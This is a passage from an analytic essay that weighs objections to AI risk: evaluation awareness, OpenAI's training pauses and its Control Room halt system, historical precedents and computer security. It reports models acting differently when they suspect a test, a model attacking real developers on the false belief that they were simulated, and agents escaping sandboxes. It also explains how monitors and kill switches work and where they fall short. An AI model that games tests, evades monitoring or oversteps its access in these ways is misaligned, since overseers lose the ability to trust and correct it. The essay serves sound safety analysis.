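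The 96% figure undermines testing only if the model is more suspicious in tests than elsewhere and the suspicion changes what it does. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. If it had the same suspicion during 96% of its ordinary work, it would be unable to tell tests from real use and might behave equally well in both.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws the same distinction between noticing a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. It found good evidence of this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That is closer to what matters than the 96% figure. But cheema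 complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Anthropic's models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the situation was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Anyone who had seen only the 7% figure would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

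Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Evaluative Other*, Gravity7's essay on how models respond to being judged, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the company's Gemini model did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a situation was artificial. It behaved less ethically when it took the situation for a puzzle or a contest.

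In July 2026, during AISI's own test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The targets were real people with no part in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

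Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real, since Mythos 5 was wrong about what was real. A failed test is therefore still important evidence, even if the model said it was in a simulation. A passed test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

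The incident also showed that testing is itself risky. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work only after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A more careful sceptic would want more than a single round of tests before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. A safety case can combine tests with monitoring, security measures and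 investigations of past incidents, so it doesn't fail just because a model recognises some of the tests. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

The best current support for the off-switch half of the objection also comes from OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents got out of a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to keep a model off the internet. It found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then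 have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly another two and a half hours until staff shut it down manually.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and said it would never resume training the model involved. This was its second pause in two months. In August it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after several of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after that attack had proved insufficient.

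In November the company announced a faster off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the research jobs running its models and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests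 for output until Control Room is working again.

This is a real answer to the claim that nobody could switch a system off. It also suggests that a developer can find and fix a fault in its off switch within weeks, learning by trial and error as other engineers do. The two pauses count against the prediction that no leading company would ever stop. In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues could point out that every leading company had ignored the call for a pause.

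However, the improvement is smaller than comparing 35 seconds with two and a half hours suggests. The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitoring system orders a halt, while the two and a half hours are counted from the alert. Most of the September delay arose because an automatic stop failed and people took time to step in. Control Room should help with failed stops, but it can help with slow human responses only if monitoring systems are allowed to stop jobs without waiting for staff.

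Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research. It handles all the company's most advanced research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs, but the company has separate arrangements for the services it sells to the public. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough for these services. Companies run large models in data centres around the world, some of which they may not control, and design the system so that no single failure takes the service down. A halt order to OpenAI's computers would also not stop a model that another company ran.

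### Being willing to stop

A company that can stop a system may still prefer to let it run. OpenAI says its August pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to rivals. When OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

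The September pause lasted eleven days and interrupted training and evaluation. Withdrawing a product that millions of customers use every day would be a much greater sacrifice, and OpenAI's users have already fought to get one model, GPT-4o, back. The pauses are good evidence that a company will make some sacrifice after an embarrassing incident, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the sacrifice were ten times greater and the warning signs less clear.

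Companies could lose less by stopping if they stopped together. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but notes that agreement with competitors may be difficult. Laws could also take the decision away from companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave companies in control of the switch, and a senator blocked it in September. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works.

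Such laws would make a shutdown more likely only if governments were themselves willing to act. An official who shuts down a system that hospitals and banks depend on will face blame for the disruption straight away, and may never prove that leaving it running would have been worse.

### Knowing when to stop

A company that is willing and able to switch off a system still needs a reason to do so at the right moment. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches the highest risk level in its safety policy, the company will "halt further development" until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary and depends on someone deciding that a model has reached that level. After the Hugging Face attack in July, outside experts argued that OpenAI's models might already have reached it, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean …* (2026).

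Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Detection is difficult partly because dangerous behaviour is rare compared with ordinary work. Suppose one job in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous jobs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million jobs, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A company that halted every flagged job would interrupt much useful work, and would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive or have staff check each alarm before stopping the job. Either change would make it more likely that a dangerous job keeps running.

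Sceptics can reply that a company can back up its monitors by pausing a suspicious job for a few minutes, looking more closely, and letting it continue if nothing is wrong. This is far less disruptive than a general pause. It is a sensible use of a fast switch and should work well against behaviour that a second look would expose, as in the September incident, when a model that was supposed to have no internet access was plainly using the internet. But if an agent does harm through work that looks like its assigned task, a reviewer would have much less to go on and might well let it continue.

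## The objection that past technologies were made safe

History seems to support the assumption that mistakes with a new technology can be corrected later. People once worried about trains, electricity and the internet, and they now use all three every day. Some sceptics conclude that past alarms were false, so the alarm about AI probably is too. Others say that many past dangers were real, but that engineers and regulators fixed them and will do the same with AI.

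These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If an alarm was false, there was nothing to fix, and comparing AI with it suggests we can relax, but a real danger was fixed only because somebody took the warning seriously and did the work.

Both are inductions, meaning that they reason from earlier cases to a new one. The false-alarm argument runs:

1. Most past alarms about new technologies were false.
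2. The alarm about AI is an alarm about a new technology.
3. So the alarm about AI is probably false.

The track-record argument runs:

1. People have made most dangerous technologies acceptably safe.
2. AI is, at worst, another dangerous technology.
3. So people will probably make AI acceptably safe.

Both arguments depend on their reference class, the earlier cases they compare AI with. AI looks much safer when compared with the printing press than with nuclear weapons, and neither argument shows which comparison is right.

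### Alarms that came to nothing

LeCun made the false-alarm argument in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. He said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had feared the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 km/h. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year, tracing the fear that our inventions will destroy us back to the myth of Prometheus.

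The usual reply is that such lists suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that got through some filter. Someone who looks for fears that now seem silly will find only technologies that turned out to be fairly safe. The lists leave out passenger airships because the people who warned that they were dangerous were right. They also leave out leaded petrol, which public health experts warned about in the 1920s and drivers in some countries could still buy a century later.

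Premise 1 is based only on technologies that turned out safe, so it means only that alarms about those technologies were mostly false. To apply the premise to AI, a sceptic would first have to know that AI will turn out safe, which is the point in dispute.

One version of the objection, which critics call the "coffeepocalypse" argument, relies on a single example. It holds that AI will prove harmless because rulers once feared coffee and coffee proved harmless. Put this simply, the argument is obviously invalid, yet intelligent people find it persuasive, which raises the question of why the example convinces them.

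People may cite the coffee example to show that alarms can be false, which hardly anyone denies. They may instead cite it to remind listeners of many similar cases, such as the panics over violent video games, but listeners could just as easily think of warnings that people ignored, such as those about tobacco. The objection needs evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and the coffee example doesn't provide it.

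A third possibility is that coffee is one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its weight depends on how the speaker found it. A person who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms make up 10% or 90% of all alarms, so finding one is no evidence of how common they are. A case drawn at random would be slightly informative. Coffee is also an awkward example of a false alarm, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise in them before the French Revolution.

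Safety researchers sometimes argue from historical examples too. They often tell the story that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no more evidence that superintelligence is possible than the safety of coffee is evidence that AI is safe.

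In November 2025, a Canadian MP put the false-alarm argument to Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, at a meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). The MP recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling by car at 100 km/h would die, and asked what was so different now. Bourgon agreed that many people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies had been wrong about their effects. But he said some had been right, and gave the example of nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet.

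Bourgon then argued that AI is "different in kind", because a system that does the sort of thinking people do could automate automation itself. This answer is better than the nuclear example because it gives a reason not to judge AI by the record of past technologies, but it is also easier to dispute. Every important technology is unprecedented in some respect, and when Bengio made a similar point in the Toronto debate, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. Bourgon's distinction matters only if automating automation makes the technology harder to control, and we can't determine whether it does from the record of past alarms.

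### What a base rate is still worth

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that a badly chosen list doesn't make base rates useless. A base rate is how often something happens across all comparable cases. If a historian collected every serious warning of technological disaster, including those that came true, most would probably still turn out to be exaggerated. That base rate is a sensible starting point when there is little direct evidence about a new danger.

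The economist Tyler Cowen described this way of thinking in a March 2020 column on the new coronavirus, quoted at length in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Cowen divided commentators into "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, and "base-raters", who doubted the worst scenarios even if they couldn't say exactly why. He acknowledged that "most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly" and cited the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that base-rate thinking is often more reliable than expert opinion. He still leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right within weeks.

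The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, takes the episode as a warning against dismissing a danger because the case for it still depends on unproven assumptions. It admits that other scares proved unfounded, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Neither the pandemic nor the scare over coffee can show how often such warnings are right, because each is a single case.

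The base rate matters less as the direct evidence gets stronger. Suppose one warning in fifty comes true, and the direct evidence about AI is five times as likely to appear if the warning is true as if it is false. The evidence then raises the odds that the warning is true from 1:49 to 5:49, a probability of about 9%. If one warning in five came true, the same evidence would give 56%. If the evidence were 500 times as likely under a true warning, the two probabilities would be 91% and 99%, and the choice of reference class would hardly matter. The evidence about future AI systems is far weaker than that, so sceptics can reasonably give the base rate substantial weight.

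Skeptics have less justification for using a base rate of zero for human extinction. Nobody could look back on a technology that killed everyone, so people would see no extinctions in the record however lucky they had been. This problem doesn't affect the record of smaller catastrophes, which leave survivors. Even the 9% in the example would be alarmingly high for a danger to everyone alive.

### Dangers that people dealt with

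The track-record argument can hold even if the alarm is justified. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises a version by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation imposes order, as happened with meatpacking and coal mining in the United States.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples include steamboats, clothing factories and early aviation. In each industry, companies competed by cutting corners on safety, because customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a company was and other people bore the harm from accidents. Regulators then made companies responsible for that harm through inspections, standards or liability, and companies stopped competing this way.

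This argument is much better than the coffee argument because it describes a mechanism that could work again. Narayanan and Kapoor think it has already worked with self-driving cars. Waymo, which they regard as the most careful of four companies, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a case where the mechanism failed. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety for years, and regulators have been slow to act. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a teenager's depression. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

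People reduced the risks from the year-2000 computer bug, aviation and nuclear power under very different conditions, so comparing the three can help show what made these successes possible.

The year-2000 bug arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers could explain the fault in a sentence, and they knew the deadline for fixing it. They could test a repair by setting a copy of the system to a date in January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day.

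People use the year-2000 bug to support both arguments. Some remember it as a false alarm and others as a danger that hard work averted. Italy and several other countries prepared far less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on old computer systems, and suppliers had already repaired some of their software. People still disagree about which argument the case supports after more than a quarter of a century, so neither side can comfortably use it as a precedent.

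The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, shows how engineers learn from a fault they don't understand at first. A Comet broke up in flight in January 1954. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes to address suspected causes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the fuselage. The earlier changes had missed this fault, and people died as a result, but manufacturers learned to design against metal fatigue.

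More recently, software in the Boeing 737 MAX responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Two crashes killed 346 people. In a narrow sense, the software did resist correction, but it couldn't detect that investigators were studying it or behave differently while they did.

**Nuclear power.** Physicists understood the chain reaction before anyone built a power station, but operators didn't always understand their own reactors. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the control rods into the core. The rods had graphite tips that briefly sped up the reaction, contributing to the explosion. Soviet specialists had seen the same effect at another plant three years earlier. Engineers later modified the remaining reactors of that type, but the town nearest Chernobyl is still uninhabited.

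Nobody can test a reactor by letting it melt down, so engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. Public opposition also contributed to the industry's safety record by reducing how much nuclear power was built. Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries raced each other to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near an accident suffer the consequences, and the backlash severely limited the technology.

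| Condition | Year-2000 bug | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people understand the fault? | Yes | Often only after a crash | The physics, but not every path to an accident | Only partly |
| Did they have a deadline or a warning? | An exact date | Crashes and near misses | Earlier accidents | Warnings, but no date |
| Could they recover from failures? | Yes | Yes, as a society | Yes, apart from some land | So far; disputed for later systems |
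| Could they test fixes? | Yes, almost completely | Yes, on the ground and in flight | Parts of the system | Partly, because models may recognise tests |
| Did the hazard resist correction? | No | Only mechanically | No | Disputed |

AI most clearly meets the condition about warnings. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI in 2026 were warnings of this kind. People have also recovered from every AI failure so far. But AI only partly meets the conditions about understanding and testing. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that nobody has solved the alignment problem, even for current systems. They also agreed that, on the current path, AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

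If safety researchers are right, the last condition separates AI from all three precedents. A metal fuselage doesn't change its behaviour to pass an inspection. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics because the survivors multiply, and doctors have never permanently solved antibiotic resistance. Human attackers adapt deliberately, which makes computer security a closer precedent than any technology in the table. A misaligned AI system that understood its situation well enough might also adapt deliberately. The history of aircraft can't settle whether training will produce such systems, which is the dispute about step 2 of the argument for catastrophe.

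On the other conditions, AI in 2026 looks rather like the Comet in early 1954. OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack also fell short, and the company, like the airline, then stopped and re-examined the problem. A sceptic can fairly call this the normal way to make a technology safe. It works as long as people can also recover when a repair is wrong and the technology fails again.

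### How many failures people can afford

Suppose powerful AI systems will cause 20 serious failures before people learn to make them safe, and that each has a chance *q* of being unrecoverable. If the failures are independent, the calculation is the same as for the 20 helpers who might each expose a plot, and the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − *q*)²⁰.

The chance is 98% when *q* is 0.1%, 82% when it is 1%, and 12% when it is 10%. Learning by trial and error therefore works very well when *q* is 0.1% and very badly when it is 10%.

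The two sides disagree about *q*, the chance that people cannot recover from a given AI failure. Nobody has measured it, and past incidents give only limited information about it. If people had recovered from 100 AI failures in a row, *q* could still plausibly be as high as 3%, since a run of 100 would then happen about 5% of the time. At 3%, the chance of recovering from all of the next 20 failures is only 54%. The calculation also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, whereas safety researchers worry about systems much more capable than any that have failed so far.

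*q* is also unlikely to stay the same. If it starts at 1% and falls by a quarter after every failure because people learn, the chance of surviving all 20 failures rises from 82% to 96%. If it starts at only 0.1% but grows by a quarter each time because the systems become more powerful, the chance falls from 98% to about 70%. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is today and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the trend.

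Sceptics have reasons to think *q* is very small. If an AI depends on people, or needs factories to do serious damage, people have many chances to stop a failure from spreading. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company with a poor attitude to safety might be so powerful that, before going out of business, "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They see this risk as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that powerful.

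### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the most developed case for expecting ordinary safety engineering to be enough. They call AI "normal" in the sense that people and institutions will absorb it over decades and can remain in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They still think it is important, and put it in the same category as electricity and the internet. The writer Scott Alexander answered the essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. In that scenario, progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research.

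The two sides disagree first about how fast people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products well each have their own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Caution slows adoption further in dangerous settings. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

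The AI Futures Project answers that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their employers. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

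Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people who cite such figures confuse having access to a technology with relying on it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

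That answer works well for the economy as a whole but less well for catastrophe, which a few reckless adopters might be enough to cause. The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that military competition is central to any arms race.

The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can do serious harm and developers could expand their trials only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current systems need, which could change. One reader of the reply objected that a teenager may be adapting evolved skills that an AI would have to learn from scratch.

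Alexander's side treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in the essay because they think a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By November 2026 they took the possibility seriously enough that the research programme Kapoor and colleagues announced included measuring it. So far, AI agents' failures at open-ended research support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

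Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that the best people are already close to that limit. Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved a good deal since the 1980s, and an observer at any earlier date could have called the experts of the day unbeatable. But Alexander admits in a footnote that the true limit could be almost anywhere, including where people are now. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people also get better at these tasks as their tools improve, including AI.

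Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many layers of protection outside the model, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the security principle of giving each system only the access it needs. They expect misaligned systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with much. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, for example, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model, while the model can't look inside its developers.

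The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against far more capable systems, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Even intelligence agencies, which have excellent computer security, worry that their own staff may be working for the enemy. The project also disputes that companies catch bad behaviour before release. In July 2025, an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

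The Grok episode partly supports both sides. The company released a plainly faulty system, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect of a careful industry, but then corrected it with little lasting harm, as they would predict. The episode is good evidence that companies can be careless, but because the fault was obvious, it doesn't show what happens when a fault is hidden.

The last major disagreement is about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled it out. They think nuclear war is different because more research would not remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent because forecasters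 also disagree widely about nuclear war, and facts that nobody yet knows could settle either question. Even if the distinction holds, it mainly supports doing the research, as astronomers did with the asteroid.

The disagreement affects policy because the two sides' precautions can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb shocks, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because that concentrates power. They acknowledge that if superintelligence is a real prospect, making powerful AI widely available could increase the risk of losing control of it.

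In their joint statement, the two groups agreed on more than they had expected. Both think AI will be a normal technology until systems can do almost everything the best people can, and that it would stop being one if such systems arrived within the next decade. Both want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and neither would let current systems control nuclear weapons, run data centres or make government decisions on their own. The three *AI 2027* authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for systems that can do almost everything the best people can, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

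According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Dots and Muse, both released in 2026, are roughly this kind of assistant. But Narayanan distinguishes between access and use, and by that distinction their popularity doesn't show whether they work well enough to meet his condition.

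## What the history of computer security does and does not show

Both sides of the dispute appeal to computer security, where the opponents are people who look for gaps and adapt when someone closes one.

Sceptics point out that society has lived through viruses, hacking and huge thefts of data, and now relies on computers more than ever. Their argument runs:

1. Experts have warned for decades that insecure computers would lead to disaster.
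2. People never made computers secure, yet the disaster did not come, because they learned to limit and repair the damage.
3. So people can probably live with imperfectly safe AI too.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same history to argue that it is extremely hard to make a system safe against an intelligent opponent:

1. A secure system has to withstand an opponent who needs to find only one gap.
2. Engineers still can't build such systems reliably, though they have tried for decades.
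3. A misaligned superintelligence would be a more capable opponent than any human hacker.
4. So nobody should expect to make one safe with present methods.

Soares discussed the comparison in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. According to the institute's summary, analogies with computer security suggest that alignment is "currently nearly impossible". Both arguments assume that ordinary computers are insecure, but they differ over how much this has mattered and whether AI would be similar.

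Critics and safety researchers also disagree about whether safety is a subject of its own. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, a philanthropist doubts that security needs to be a separate topic in computer science. Many people think the same about AI safety, assuming that good engineers will make AI safe in the course of making it work. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky answers by quoting the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security requires thinking about how things "can be made to fail".

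Schneier does not share Yudkowsky's conclusion. He knows the security record very well but does not find it a reason to expect the worst. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That same week, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

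### The record since the Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. Bellovin (2007) recounts in *The Future of Internet Security* that it spread in several ways, including by guessing passwords and exploiting buggy software, and disabled many machines. A rough estimate at the time was 6,000, about a tenth of the internet. Morris apparently meant no damage, but a design mistake let copies pile up on infected machines until those machines could do little else. Eleven months earlier, an animated Christmas card had sent itself to everyone in its recipients' address files.

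One of the bugs Morris used was a buffer overflow. A program sets aside space in memory for an input, such as a name, but doesn't check how long the input is. An input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can change what the program does. The remedy is to check the length every time. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had urged this in a 1980 lecture, noting "with fear and horror" that programmers had still not learned the lesson. In 2007, Bellovin was still seeing buffer overflows.

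Programmers have since removed most such errors from software written in languages that make the check automatically, such as Java, Python and Rust. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in safer languages. Eavesdropping on web traffic has also become much harder, because browsers and websites now encrypt it by default.

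Other weaknesses have lasted. The Morris worm guessed passwords in 1988. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a kind of database flaw programmers have known how to prevent for more than twenty years.

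Most of the security flaws that have become rare did so because new tools removed them for everybody, without programmers having to remember anything. Preventing the flaws that persist requires millions of people and organisations to do the right thing every time. If researchers found a training method that reliably produced aligned systems and required no extra resources, it would probably spread, though perhaps slowly, as safer programming languages have. If alignment needs constant care from every developer, failures are more likely to persist, as they have with passwords.

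### What patching needs

Patching means changing software after its release to remove a flaw. It works only if someone notices the flaw, someone writes a fix, and the owners of the affected machines install it.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how delays in disclosing a software flaw and installing the fix can leave computers open to attack. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw years earlier and reportedly kept it secret so that it could use it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after the agency lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw. Two months later, enough machines were still unpatched for WannaCry to disrupt hospitals across England.

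AI has made finding and fixing flaws much quicker. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the project maintaining the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But patch installation has not kept up. The NCSC said in its annual report that even attackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws for which a patch already existed.

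Owners sometimes have good reasons to patch slowly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, for instance by cutting off staff who work remotely. In November, American policymakers were dealing with outages that, according to Johnson, seemed to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* advises organisations to rank vulnerabilities by the harm they could do, how easily an attacker could reach the system, and how easy they are to exploit, which means accepting that some will stay open for a while.

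Correcting an AI model is harder than patching software in some ways and easier in others. Noticing the fault is harder if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fixing it is harder too, because a trained model has no faulty line of code for engineers to find and replace. They can retrain the model on examples of better behaviour, but they may be unable to tell whether they have removed the fault or only its visible signs. Installing the fix can be far easier, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once, without waiting for each of them to install an update.

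That advantage disappears once anyone can download the model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that many attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The developers may since have improved their safeguards, but they can't recall copies already downloaded.

### Living with insecure systems

The most interesting form of the sceptics' argument comes from *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), a paper by the University of Minnesota mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who was not writing about AI. He wrote that a Martian who arrived in 2010 would conclude that computer security was in crisis, and would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Yet none of the giant disasters that experts kept predicting had happened, and the world economy had done well, in large part because of these insecure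 machines.

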